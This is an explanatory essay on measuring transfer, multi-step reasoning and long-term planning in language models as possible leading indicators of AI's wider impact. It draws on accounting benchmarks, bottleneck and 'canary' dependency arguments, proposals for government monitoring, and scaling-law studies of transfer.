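# Tracking Transfer, Multi-Step Reasoning and Long-Term Planning in Language Models

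## The three capabilities and how language models are tested

A language model is a computer program that estimates which words are likely to come next in a text. By repeating that step, it can write an answer, a program or a command to other software. Companies now build these models into agents, which are systems that can reply, open files, run code and post entries. Laboratories, governments and independent researchers test the models to learn what they can do and how fast their abilities are changing.

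Some people who track AI capabilities watch three more closely than the rest, hoping that these will improve before AI's wider effects arrive and so give warning of them. Transfer is better or faster performance on a new task because of what the system learned on other tasks. Multi-step reasoning means reaching an answer through a chain of inferences in which later steps depend on earlier ones. Long-term planning means choosing and revising actions to get results many steps later. Each appears in proposals for monitoring AI, though no single source presents the three as a standard list.

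Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing and code. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

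As a running example, suppose a small furniture maker asks a model to close its accounts for September. The model has to enter the last bills, match the firm's ledger to its bank statement, add September costs that haven't been billed yet, and calculate the month's profit. The firm uses accounting software that the model has never seen.

### Transfer and recall

The unfamiliar package illustrates transfer. During pretraining the model will have seen double-entry bookkeeping, in which every transaction appears as both a debit and a credit, and probably the manuals of several other packages. If that learning helps it find where this package records a supplier's bill, the model has transferred some of what it learned. Strictly, the word "because" in the definition requires a comparison with a system that never had the earlier learning.

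Recall can produce the same score. The "new" package may be an old one with different colours, or the furniture maker's books may resemble those of a tutorial company that appears all over the web. *Neural networks that overcome classic challenges through practice* (Irie and Lake, 2024) uses the term "systematic generalization" for the stronger ability that critics of neural networks have long asked for, which is handling new combinations of familiar parts. A child who knows "skip", "jump" and "jump twice" can work out "skip twice". The paper also notes that large models train on trillions of words, where a child needs millions, so any given test is less likely to lie outside their training data. Success on a task that looks new to the tester is therefore weaker evidence when it comes from a model than when it comes from a person.

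Testers can write their material from scratch to avoid contamination, the plainest form of the problem, in which test tasks or their answers appear in the training data. For *APEX-Accounting*, a benchmark of month-end work, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) invented whole companies and screened every document against public sources. This rules out memory of those particular files, but not of very similar ones. In the furniture maker's case, a useful check would be to rename the menus and move the functions around. This should lower a model's score a lot if it had memorised a sequence of clicks, but only a little if it had learned bookkeeping.

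### Reasoning and knowledge

Matching the ledger to the bank takes several dependent steps. Suppose the bank statement shows £18,400 at the end of September and the ledger shows £20,150. A customer's payment of £2,600 went into the ledger on the 30th and reached the bank two days later, a £900 cheque to a timber yard has not cleared, and the bank took a £50 fee that nobody entered in the ledger. The adjusted bank balance is 18,400 + 2,600 − 900 = £20,100, and the adjusted ledger balance is 20,150 − 50 = £20,100. The fee then goes into the ledger and lowers the month's profit by £50. A model that overlooks the late payment is left with a £2,600 difference, and any entry it invents to remove that difference makes the figures that follow wrong.

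A model can reason correctly through such a chain and still give a wrong answer because it started from a false premise. In *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark built from recent Japanese certification exams in finance, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 failed one accountancy question in all three runs without tools. Its reasoning was apparently sound, but it applied rules that an amendment had changed in March 2026. With tools, it looked up the law in force on the exam's reference date and answered correctly all three times.

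A model's knowledge can also be mistaken for reasoning. GPT-4 averaged 85.1% across four professional accounting exams in 2023. Benchek and colleagues cite this result but report much lower scores on accounting work itself. In *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, Kern, Bennett and colleagues (2026) give one reason for the gap: a model can reach a correct intermediate result, then fail to use it and post an incorrect entry. A model has few chances to make this mistake on an exam of short, separate questions.

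### Planning, following a plan, and long inputs

A good bookkeeper plans the monthly close. She asks for the electricity meter reading on the first day because the reply takes a week and a later figure depends on it, even though the request does nothing for the accounts that day. She keeps the month unlocked until the reading arrives, and reorders the work if the bank's data feed fails.

Carrying out someone else's plan requires much less than making one. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Take the Grunt Work Out of Pamarco's Close* describes a system that does this at Pamarco, a maker of printing and packaging components. Every hour, its agents check for unfinished tasks for closing the books, start any whose prerequisites are complete, and email a report. Staff handle approvals and problems. According to the Microsoft case study behind the article, Pamarco has automated about 40% of its closing tasks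 this way. As described, the system follows an order already set by the task list, so its success is not evidence of planning, though it may well be useful.

People also confuse a long task with a long input. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of research on agents, separate three properties that the literature often runs together:

- The horizon of a task is the number of decisions or actions it requires.
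- Context length belongs to the model: how much text it can take into account at once.
- Long-term memory belongs to the whole system: whether information from one step or session is still available later.

Handing the model a full year of ledger entries and asking which invoice the firm paid twice makes a long input and a short task. The September close might involve two hundred actions on documents of a page each. Whether the model still knows in October how it treated the van lease in September is a question of memory. (The similar phrase "time horizon" describes what a system can do: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate.)

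### One missing cost, several explanations

Suppose the finished accounts leave out about £700 of electricity that the firm used in September but has not yet been billed for. The error looks the same whatever caused it, so a tester can try to tell the possible causes apart by changing one feature of the job and running it again.

| What failed | How it led to the missing cost | Change before the next run |
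|---|---|---|
| Transfer | The model could not work out how this package records an unbilled cost | Use a package it knows |
| Knowledge | It did not know that unbilled costs belong in the month | State the rule |
| Search | It never opened the file with the meter reading | Attach the file |
| Planning | It locked the month before the reading arrived | Supply an ordered task list |
| Reasoning | It had the rule and the reading and still concluded that nothing was owed | Ask the same thing as one short question |

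The changes are not perfectly clean. A task list with the line "add unbilled electricity" gives away the rule as well as the order.

Real failures tend to have more than one cause. In one case described by Benchek and colleagues, Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 had to check whether a law firm had correctly recorded costs it had advanced for clients. The model found the relevant bills but never opened the addendum with instructions on how to treat them. It then took a zero balance in the client-costs account as a sign that the costs were recorded correctly, when the balance was zero because the firm had booked $23,500 of lawyers' fees in the wrong place. The paper classes the incomplete search as the primary failure and the faulty inference as secondary. Anyone who read only the final answer would probably have attributed the failure to reasoning.

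The same authors sorted 74 failures by the three best models, using another model to assign the categories. Reasoning accounted for 59% to 79% of each model's failures, and planning and reflection for only three of the 74. These counts don't show that planning is nearly solved, because the reasoning category includes cases where a model forgets its own earlier result or misses a dependency between steps, which other people might well classify as planning failures. The benchmark also presents every company at a single month end, so it can't show how a poor choice in one month affects later months.

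### How a test is run

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. APEX-Accounting has 160 tasks, written by 42 accounting experts and spread over ten fictional companies. The instructions are short, like a request from a manager. They leave out methods that a competent accountant would know, and usually the file names too. If they spelled out every step, the score would mostly measure whether a model can follow instructions.

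The harness is the software around the model during a test: its instructions, tools, memory and limits. Here the model could choose among 91 tools and had at most 500 steps and 5 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Benchek and colleagues also tried a second harness, modelled on one used by the finance-software company Ramp, and the average score rose by only 1.2 percentage points. Chen and colleagues, however, report that the harness often limits how long a task an agent can finish. The two findings may be compatible, because both accounting harnesses offered the same working tools, so comparing them can't show how a model would do without those tools. The budget made a much larger difference for some models. Claude Fable 5, for example, scored 11.8% with $1 per task and 55.2% with $50.

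Then there is the number of attempts. If a model has probability *p* of solving a given task on each independent attempt, then over *k* attempts

- the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*;
- the chance of success every time is *p*^*k*.

With *p* at one half and eight attempts, the chance of at least one success is 99.6% and the chance of succeeding every time is 0.4%. The APEX team ran every task eight times. Claude Fable 5 fully solved a task on 9.5% of attempts. If all tasks were equally hard for it, it would be expected to solve about 55% of them at least once in eight tries. It solved 20.1%, so its successes must cluster on a minority of tasks. No model solved more than 2.6% of the tasks on all eight attempts, which is the relevant figure for a firm that won't check the work.

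Scoring can hide this. Each APEX task has about 14 yes-or-no criteria. Another model marks the answers, and it agreed with the majority of human experts 97.1% of the time. The headline score is the average share of criteria met, and Claude Fable 5 leads with 56.4%. Mercor, the company that made the test, reports in *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* that at least one model earned some credit on more than 95% of the tasks. But 58% of the tasks were never fully solved by any model.

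The scores are low partly by design. The team started with 599 candidate tasks, found that leading models scored consistently high on them, and kept only the hardest companies to avoid saturation, the point at which the best systems all score so near the top that their scores no longer show which is better. A test without that filter can give a very different impression of whether a model can close a company's books. DualEntry, an accounting-software company that runs its own benchmark, reports 91.1% overall for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and 91.7% on month-end close for the best model in that category, Kimi K3. DualEntry tested newer models and used different tasks and scoring, so we can't tell from the two results how much of the gap is progress.

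A human baseline, the measured score, time or cost of people on the same tasks, helps in judging what counts as good, but a single "human score" may be misleading. Asianet Newsable's *AI vs Accountants* reports on another Mercor study, in which twelve licensed accountants averaged 37% on four month-end tasks, with individual scores ranging from 0% to almost 90%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% over 20 attempts. By contrast, when Mercor had independent experts redo 20 of the APEX tasks as a quality check, the experts disagreed with the official answers on just 3 of 276 criteria, although the tasks and conditions were different and the check was not meant as a baseline.

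*MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark of financial spreadsheets, reports no human pass rate, on the grounds that the result would depend on the modellers' experience, the time they had and whether a colleague reviewed their work. Human baselines also depend on how results are counted. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* puts the human baseline on a set of hard mathematics problems at about 30% when it averages over teams, and at 52% when it allows "multiple shots on goal". The article expresses doubt about the adjustment behind both figures.

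### What makes an indicator leading

The idea of a leading indicator comes from the study of the business cycle. *Lagging, Leading, And Coincident Indicators*, an encyclopedia article, defines leading indicators as those that generally turn before the economy's peaks and troughs, coincident indicators as those that turn at about the same time, and lagging indicators as those that turn afterwards. The order can be stable because some activities have to come before others. A builder, for example, needs a permit before hiring anyone, so permits tend to fall before a recession. The number of people on payrolls is a coincident indicator because it falls roughly with the economy, and the average length of unemployment is a lagging one because it keeps growing after the recovery has begun.

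A leading indicator must move before the outcome and also improve the forecast of it. Sales of Christmas cards rise before sales of turkeys every year, but a forecaster can already predict the rise in turkey sales from the date. Let *Y* be the outcome, such as the share of month-end work that small firms hand over to AI, and let *X* be a benchmark score. An analyst forecasts *Y* some months ahead from its own past values, then repeats the forecast with the past values of *X* added. *X* leads *Y* if it moves first and the second forecast has smaller errors on data not used to fit it.

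AI measures can easily fail this test. Scores and adoption have both been rising, so whichever started earlier will appear to lead the other. Other obstacles can delay adoption after a capability arrives. PYMNTS reports that 90% of finance chiefs named integration complexity as a barrier to further automation, up from 67% in 2025. If that delay varies a lot, the score is a poor predictor of when the effect will come. According to Financial Edge's *Leading, Lagging & Coincident Economic Indicators*, an indicator should lead consistently and not fluctuate erratically.

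Economists also ask whether a data series gets revised later, which is on the checklist in University at Albany's *Leading Economic Indicators*. Past benchmark scores change too when testers correct faulty tasks and re-run old models in a better harness. A fair test of whether a benchmark gave warning therefore has to use the scores available at the time.

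## Why these capabilities are expected to come before broad impact

People who expect transfer, reasoning and planning to improve before AI has wider effects rely on an argument about how capabilities depend on one another. Nobody has found a rule for AI as firm as the rule that building permits come before construction. Most of the argument dates from 2016 to 2021, when AI systems were much weaker than today's.

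In *AI Governance*, a research agenda from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Dafoe (2018) lists several ways AI might improve quickly across many tasks at once. One is that many important tasks could depend on the same underlying capability, so that achieving it would make progress possible on all of them. He cites deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, as a precedent because it brought advances in image recognition, translation, speech recognition and game playing. He thinks a large future advance in transfer learning could perhaps set off others in many areas.

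In the furniture maker's case, a model that can work out an unfamiliar accounting package from its general knowledge of bookkeeping can probably work out an unfamiliar payroll system too. Someone tracking the model who saw it improve with accounting packages would have some reason to expect it to improve with payroll systems, even without testing it on them.

### When one input holds back the rest

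Dafoe also points out that technical advances often need several inputs together, and that plenty of one can't make up for a lack of another. Powered flight seems to have had to wait for a good enough internal-combustion engine. In a footnote he writes this as a function:

f(X, Y, Z) = min(X, Y, Z)

Suppose progress equals the lowest of three inputs, X, Y and Z. If X is 0 while Y and Z are 1, progress is 0, and raising X to 1 raises progress to 1. Dafoe calls this an unjammed bottleneck. If X and Y are both 0 and Z is 1, then Z is an overhang, a stock of something useful that has no effect until the other inputs rise. His examples of overhang include spare computing power and digitised science textbooks that no machine has yet read.

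Suppose closing the month's accounts takes planning, reasoning and transfer, and a tester can score a model on each from 0 to 10. The scores below are invented.

| Case | Planning | Reasoning | Transfer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Reasoning rises by 3 | 2 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Planning rises by 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Planning rises by 6 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

Adding three points to planning raises the result by three, but adding three points to reasoning does not change it. Adding six points to planning raises the result by only four, because reasoning then becomes the limiting input. Someone who tracked only reasoning scores would have seen a big improvement in the second row and wrongly predicted that the result would rise.

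A shared capability can also be the bottleneck. Suppose several jobs depend on a shared input, X, and each also needs an input of its own, so each job's result is min(X, own input). If X is 2 and the jobs' own inputs are 7 for bookkeeping, 6 for contract review and 4 for customer support, all three results are 2. If X rises to 5, the results become 5, 5 and 4. A tracker that measured X could have forecast most of the change in all three occupations. This is roughly the argument for tracking a few general capabilities instead of testing every job.

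This argument assumes that the minimum is the right function. If the inputs can substitute for one another, an average may fit better. The starting average is (2 + 6 + 7) / 3 = 5, and adding three points to any input raises it to 6, so improving the scarcest input matters no more than improving the others. Real work probably falls between these two cases. In the Japanese exam question described earlier, a search tool made up for Claude Fable 5 not knowing about a rule change. A task list written by a person can similarly make up for poor planning. The minimum is most useful as a warning that a capability can improve greatly without any visible effect, and that anyone tracking capabilities needs some idea of which input is scarcest.

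### Core open problems

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a post for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy written two years before Dafoe's agenda, Karnofsky (2016) asked whether any such shared capability would exist. He described two views of how AI might progress. In one, every intellectual job needs its own method. A machine scientist might need one algorithm to read the literature and a fundamentally different one to spot an important question. Progress would then take a very large number of specialised insights, and no single measure could provide much warning. In the other, a few broadly applicable methods lead to rapid progress on a very wide range of tasks.

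Karnofsky noticed that people's answers tended to match their intuitions about the brain. Those who thought its architecture was hugely varied expected many separate insights, and those who thought it reused a small set of algorithms expected a few broad ones. He judged that neuroscience and AI research were compatible with either view. Most past progress in AI had looked specialised to him, but recent results suggested the opposite. In ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition contest, the best team's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, after researchers adopted deep learning. A trained human had an error rate of 5.1%. Deep learning was also improving speech recognition, and one system built on it had reached human-like scores on many Atari games without being specially tuned for each one.

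Meanwhile, three researchers who advised Karnofsky were drawing up a list of what he calls "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that seem important and that people can do, but that researchers had not yet reproduced in machines. Three more researchers later joined them. From their discussions, Karnofsky concluded that the total number of problems was not clearly large, that many might have overlapping solutions, and that further work on deep learning might solve many of them. He found it "easy to imagine (though far from certain)" that progress on a few would let AI match or surpass people in many domains.

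This is weak evidence, and Karnofsky acknowledges most of its limitations. The three advisers were his friends, early in their careers and not representative of the field, and they might have missed some problems. The list was not public when he wrote, so outsiders could not tell whether it was short because few obstacles remained or because six people with similar training had thought of similar obstacles.

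In a 2016 study of AI forecasts for the same organisation, Muehlhauser describes how people turn a list like this into a date. In his example, someone argues that human-level AI requires hierarchical planning (breaking a large goal into smaller ones), long-term memory, and a way to join logical reasoning with statistical learning, and that if nobody is close to any of these, it must be at least 20 years away. But he adds that he had not seen anyone base such estimates on much more than intuition.

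### Mapping what unlocks what

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposed a method for working out which missing abilities should come first, which a list alone doesn't show. It followed an earlier workshop paper, *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020). A canary, named after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of bad air, is a milestone chosen because many later capabilities are thought to depend on it.

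The people running the exercise first choose an event they want to be warned about, such as the automation of tasks across many jobs, and then take three steps.

1. **Elicit the milestones.** They interview experts from several fields and keep each to what that person knows. They ask machine-learning researchers about the limits of the methods they use every day, and psychologists about the human abilities that machines lack. Each limitation, turned round, becomes a milestone: "it can't learn from a few examples" becomes "it learns from a few examples". A survey of a larger group can check which milestones are widely accepted.
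2. **Draw the dependencies.** The experts join the milestones with arrows. An arrow from A to B means, at the least, that progress on A allows further progress on B. The group can agree on a stricter meaning, such as that B is impossible without A. Members can draw their own maps and merge them in a guided discussion, or draw one together and vote when they can't agree.
3. **Pick the canaries.** A milestone qualifies if many arrows lead out of it, or if it is a bottleneck, the only way through to some very important later milestone. The experts have to decide how many arrows count as many. Cremer and Whittlestone lean towards a low bar, on the grounds that a missed warning costs more than a false alarm.

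A small map, built from dependencies that Cremer and Whittlestone describe in words, shows how the last step works:

- abstract representations → grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation, flexible memory
- flexible memory → reinterpreting old data, learning from changing data, continual learning, analogical reasoning, navigating brittle environments
- concept formation → positing unobservables
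- positing unobservables → causal reasoning

The abstract representations must allow variable binding, which means using a symbol as a placeholder for different contents. For example, "supplier" can stand for any firm in a rule about unpaid bills. Flexible memory is the ability to store knowledge, find it when it is useful, and update it. Positing unobservables means reasoning about things that are not visible in a scene, such as a person's intentions. A brittle environment is a complex one that gives no clear or quick feedback.

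Cremer and Whittlestone give a reason for each arrow out of flexible memory. For example, to act well when the reward comes long after the action, a system has to remember what it did, connect that with what happened later, and revise its guesses. The bookkeeper who asks for a meter reading on the first of the month has to remember a week later why she is still waiting for it.

| Milestone | Arrows leading out | Milestones reached in all |
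|---|---|---|
| Abstract representations | 4 | 11 |
| Flexible memory | 5 | 5 |
| Concept formation | 1 | 2 |
| Positing unobservables | 1 | 1 |

Flexible memory ranks first if the experts count only direct arrows, and abstract representations rank first if they count everything downstream. Positing unobservables has one arrow on this small map, but it is the only route to causal reasoning, so it could be a bottleneck. The ranking is also fragile, because removing the arrow from abstract representations to flexible memory lowers the 11 in the table to 5. Two experts who disagree about that arrow could disagree about which milestone to watch.

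Cremer and Whittlestone tried the method on high-level machine intelligence, which they define as AI that performs like an average adult on the cognitive measures needed for economically relevant tasks. They took their milestones from interviews with 25 experts in computer science, cognitive science, neuroscience and other fields. But they drew the map themselves, without the group deliberation that they say gives the method its value, and they call the map "far from definitive". From it they identified three candidate canaries: flexible memory, positing unobservables, and representations that allow variable binding.

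Transfer, multi-step reasoning and long-term planning overlap with the longer list of milestones from the interviews, not with the canaries themselves. That list includes applying what was learned in one domain to another, which is transfer. It also includes mathematical reasoning, described partly as following a logical deduction, and the ability to navigate brittle environments, which is close to long-term planning. On the small map, arrows point to both mathematical reasoning and brittle environments, so the canaries are supposed to unlock them.

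If the map is right, tracking reasoning and planning gives a later warning than tracking the canaries. But it relies on fewer guesses about what leads to what, and researchers can test a model by giving it a task and seeing whether it succeeds. The map ends at a capability, so it doesn't cover how long broad impact takes after that.

### Reasons to doubt the order

Dafoe also gives the opposing case. He writes that technological progress, including in AI, tends to be "gradual, piecemeal, uneven, and spatially diffuse". If that continues, some transformative capabilities should arrive long before others. When he wrote, game-playing programs were far better than people at some games and far worse at others. He notes that general reasoning might also come in several kinds, and that AI could become superhuman at some while staying below human level at the rest. In that case, rising scores in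 mathematics would be a poor predictor of performance in legal work.

A system also doesn't have to be general to matter. Dafoe thinks it plausible that AI could become extremely good at surveillance, hacking or even inventing, in circuit design for example, before anyone builds a general reasoner. He also mentions that the AI researcher Yann LeCun expects specialised defensive systems to beat general ones because they are specialised. Karnofsky defines transformative AI by the size of its effects, which would have to match those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. His definition deliberately includes systems that speed up a few important sciences but are limited at everything else. Someone who tracked only three general capabilities might miss any of these systems. Dafoe also points out that small changes in the cost or performance of an existing capability can add up until they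 transform an industry, so there may be no milestone to watch.

Timing is a further problem. In the function min(X, Y, Z), the result rises at the same moment as the scarcest input, and the arrows on a canary map have no dates. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that their method assumes some lag between milestones, and that in some cases a canary could lead to very rapid progress on the next milestones. One reason effects might follow quickly, according to Dafoe, is that training a system can take far more computing power than running it, so once training is finished, a developer could use the same machines to run thousands of copies. Karnofsky's companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, warns that rapid and unexpected improvement would make it harder for society to prepare.

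The original argument contains a tension, because when more tasks depend on one shared capability, its score can forecast more, but more also changes at once when the capability arrives. In the example of the three jobs, if a single new model raises X from 2 to 5, the score and all three jobs change together, so the score gives no advance warning. If X instead climbs through 3 and 4 over two years, and firms hand over the work only at 5, the rising score gives two years' warning. Early warning therefore requires either a shared capability that improves gradually or a delay before people use it. Slow adoption may well provide that delay, but its length is uncertain.

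A milestone can also come too early to be useful. In an appendix on forecasting, Dafoe lets E stand for an important event that has happened or is near, and Y for the indicator having been reached. A good indicator, he says, should satisfy

P(Y | E) ≈ 1 and P(not Y | not E) ≈ 1.

So the indicator should have been reached when the event is near, but not long before. A milestone reached 20 years before the event fails the second condition for most of that time, even if the event depended on it. Grammar is probably such a milestone. A language model has to form sentences before it can do office work, but for a long time this ability gave little idea of when the office work would follow.

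### How the early lists have aged

Karnofsky's 2016 post names unsupervised learning, or learning from data that nobody has labelled, as one unsolved problem that might prove very hard and slow the field dramatically. Today's language models all begin with pretraining on text, which is generally seen as a form of unsupervised learning, so the method that worried people in 2016 has become standard. Much the same training now produces systems that can translate, write programs and post journal entries, which also supports the idea of a few broadly applicable approaches.

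AI systems gained other listed capabilities quickly. In 2018 Dafoe wrote that they still failed at Winograd schemas, short questions about what a word refers to, such as "If the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big, what is too big?" Language models now answer such questions easily. The interview-based list that Cremer and Whittlestone used in 2021 includes grammar and reading comprehension. Two years later GPT-4 scored well on professional accounting exams, which it could hardly have done without both.

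Flexible memory is harder to judge. Claude Fable 5's mistake over the amended accountancy rule suggests that it had not learned continually in the experts' sense. Yet models now carry out office tasks with many steps, using files, notes and search tools in place of some of that memory. This is compatible with reading the arrow as "progress on the earlier ability helps the later one", but it counts against the stricter reading, that the later ability is impossible without the earlier one.

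It is difficult to name a test that would settle whether current models have variable binding or can posit unobservables. Dafoe wanted indicators clear enough that judges would not argue afterwards about whether they had been reached, and these two do not meet that standard. Muehlhauser had suggested that it is probably easier to forecast what machines will be able to do than how they will do it, because economic incentives favour the result over any one method. The history of the canaries so far seems to support his view, which is a reason to track transfer, reasoning and planning instead, provided that testers define them by what a system does.

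Progress has also been uneven, as predicted. Three years after GPT-4's exam results, the best models still rarely completed a whole task on APEX-Accounting. That test is hard by design, which exaggerates the contrast, but a model with broad training can clearly be strong at one part of an occupation and weak at another. So far, the idea of a common capability has explained why AI improved at so many things better than it has predicted which things AI would do first.

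Muehlhauser also confidently predicted that high-level machine intelligence would not arrive within ten years. His suggested definition requires a machine to match the median worker in 95% of the occupations listed by the US government, after no more than six months of training. The ten years ended in 2026, and no machine meets that definition. But many of those occupations involve manual work, so slow progress in robotics alone would have made him right. His correct prediction is therefore little evidence that planning, memory and reasoning were the right capabilities to list.

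### Who does the monitoring

Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, argued that governments should do much of this work themselves. They wrote that progress in AI had repeatedly caught governments by surprise, and that the usual response of calling experts together was too slow and ad hoc. They compared their proposal to governments' existing use of inflation figures to manage the economy. Clark worked at Anthropic, one of the companies whose products governments would examine under the proposal.

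Measurement reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring repeats the measurement to detect changes. Governments could study both the systems already in use and the capabilities still in development. To track capabilities in development, they could follow research papers, benchmark results, and inputs such as data and computing power. These inputs may sometimes give an earlier sign of progress than test scores do.

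One of their suggestions is in effect a measure of transfer. Researchers have made harder versions of the ImageNet test, one with photographs that are naturally difficult for AI and another with cartoons and sculptures of the same kinds of object. A government could track scores on both the original and the harder versions. If only the original score rose, the systems would be getting better at familiar pictures but not at generalising.

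Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to set the aims and keep the core data, while universities and companies did some of the work. They thought this would produce results that policymakers could use and help public employees understand the technology. They also warned that a government might set up a measurement office with no connection to the people who make decisions. To avoid this, they recommended small pilot projects, each for a specific policy need, such as tracking the use of AI for particular economic tasks. Governments would examine only what an ordinary customer could buy, without seeking access to companies' internal systems. This makes the scheme easier to accept, but a government would learn little about a new model until its developer released it.

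Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments did not act, companies would deploy harmful systems that nobody could check, and surprised lawmakers would pass hurried laws. They also expected private interests to pay for measurement that suited their commercial needs.

The accounting tests described earlier support at least part of that last prediction, since Mercor, Ramp and DualEntry are all businesses. Their commercial interests affect which tasks get tested, though this does not make the scores wrong. AI developers also test their own models, and research groups such as Epoch AI publish independent results. Some governments have built their own testing capacity, including the United Kingdom, whose AI Security Institute tests advanced models. The work in 2026 is therefore divided between public and private bodies, as Whittlestone and Clark expected. However, they wanted governments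 to choose what to measure, and companies have largely made that choice in accounting.

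## Measuring transfer to tasks a model was not trained on

Researchers have three main ways to measure transfer. With the furniture maker's accounting package, they could compare how many sample entries a pretrained model and a model trained from scratch each need to learn it. They could test a model on the package with no manual and few or no examples. Or they could train a model on something else, such as tax problems, and check whether it gets better at bookkeeping.

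Counting the data saved and training in another field both require training models, so these methods suit developers, as well as researchers who work with open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download). Someone tracking a closed commercial model from outside can usually only give it new tasks, and must then argue that the tasks are new to it.

### Counting the training data saved

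Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) introduced the clearest unit for transfer in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*. At OpenAI, they trained many networks to predict Python code. They trained some only on Python. They trained others first on English text, or on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages, and then fine-tuned them on Python. They measured success by loss, a number that falls as a model gets better at predicting the next piece of text.

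Suppose a pretrained model fine-tunes on D_F characters of Python and reaches a certain loss. A model of the same size with no pretraining would need more Python, D_E characters in all, to reach the same loss. The difference is the effective data transferred:

D_T = D_E − D_F

If a model fine-tuned on 1 million characters does as well as an untrained one given 51 million, pretraining was worth 50 million characters of Python. As long as Python was scarce, D_T followed a simple formula:

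D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. For pretraining on English, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. With a 40-million-parameter model and 300,000 characters of Python, this gives

D_T = 19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 19,000 × 9.68 × 774 ≈ 142 million characters.

Pretraining on English was therefore equivalent to training on about 475 times the Python that the model actually saw. The paper's own illustration of this case gives roughly 1,000 times, so the formula is accurate here only to within a factor of about two. For the mix of text and other code, k was 210,000, α was 0.096 and β stayed at 0.38, which gives about 546 million characters. This is nearly four times as much transfer as from English, as one would expect from a source closer to Python.

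The formula also implies that transfer matters most when there is little Python data. Ten times as much Python raises D_T by only half, so the multiplier drops from 475 to about 72. D_T also grows with model size, by a factor of 2.4 for ten times as many parameters, so larger models gain predictably more from the same pretraining.

The English text might have contained some stray Python, in which case the result would reflect recall rather than transfer. Before any fine-tuning, the larger models did about as well as if 0.3% of their text had been Python. Hernandez and colleagues then added another 0.3% of Python to the text. If hidden Python had explained the original result, the effective data should have doubled, but it rose 4.5-fold, so they concluded that most of the effect was transfer. They also found that transfer can be negative. When Python was plentiful, small pretrained models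 did worse than small models trained on Python alone, as if what they had learned earlier had become too hard to change.

The formula rests on one target language, and the authors did not know whether it would hold for other pairs of subjects. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) proposed a different one, in which the loss on the new task is

L = (A × p^−α + G) × f^−β + E

Here p is the amount of pretraining data, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, E is the loss that no training can remove, and G, the new term, is the transfer gap. (The exponents differ from those above.) As p grows, the first term in the brackets shrinks towards zero but G stays, so G limits how much any amount of that pretraining can help. Anyone tracking transfer would want to know G for the jobs that matter, because a large G means that developers will need data from the job itself. According to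 the paper, another formula may well predict better.

The Python experiment would be hard to repeat on a leading model today. Developers now routinely include code in pretraining, so Python is no longer a new task, and training a second model of that size from scratch for comparison would be very expensive.

### Training in one field and testing in another

Much of the recent progress in reasoning has come from training on mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, asked whether the gains carry over. They tested more than 20 open-weight reasoning models on mathematics, on other kinds of reasoning (science, programming, medicine and planning), and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. Most models that had become good at mathematics did not improve in the other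 areas.

The models differed in many ways, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They started from one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, and trained copies of it on the same set of mathematics problems. One copy imitated worked solutions written by a larger model. Another used reinforcement learning and received a reward only for correct answers. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Test | Before | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
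|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Both copies became much better at mathematics, by similar amounts. But the imitating copy got worse at programming and following instructions, while the other improved or held steady on every test.

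The models' outputs suggest a reason. When asked for a resignation email, the copy trained by reinforcement learning chose words that the original model would have ranked differently in only 14 places. The copy trained by imitation did so in 158 places, and many of the new words were "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively". It was apparently writing the email the way it had learned to work through mathematics problems.

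Huan and colleagues measure transfer with a Transferability Index, which is the average relative gain on another group of tests divided by the average relative gain in mathematics, multiplied by 100. A score above zero means positive transfer. For tasks that need little reasoning, the index was +29.3 after reinforcement learning and −41.2 after imitation.

The index is much less reliable for the other reasoning tests, because the planning test dominates it. The planning score started at 10.7%, so a rise to 65.4% counts as a relative gain of more than 500%. The paper reports an index of 79.6 for reinforcement learning and 68.6 for imitation, but recalculating from the printed scores gives about 84 and 86, which reverses their order. Without the planning test, the index is about 15 for reinforcement learning and roughly zero for imitation. A third copy, which imitated shorter solutions, has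 the highest index, 741.5, because the index divides by the gain in mathematics, and this copy's gain was small, the lowest of the three.

The planning gain is suspicious because all three copies, though trained in different ways, ended between 65% and 70%. A model that has only been pretrained often fails to give its answer in the form a test expects, so some of the gain may come from learning to answer in that form.

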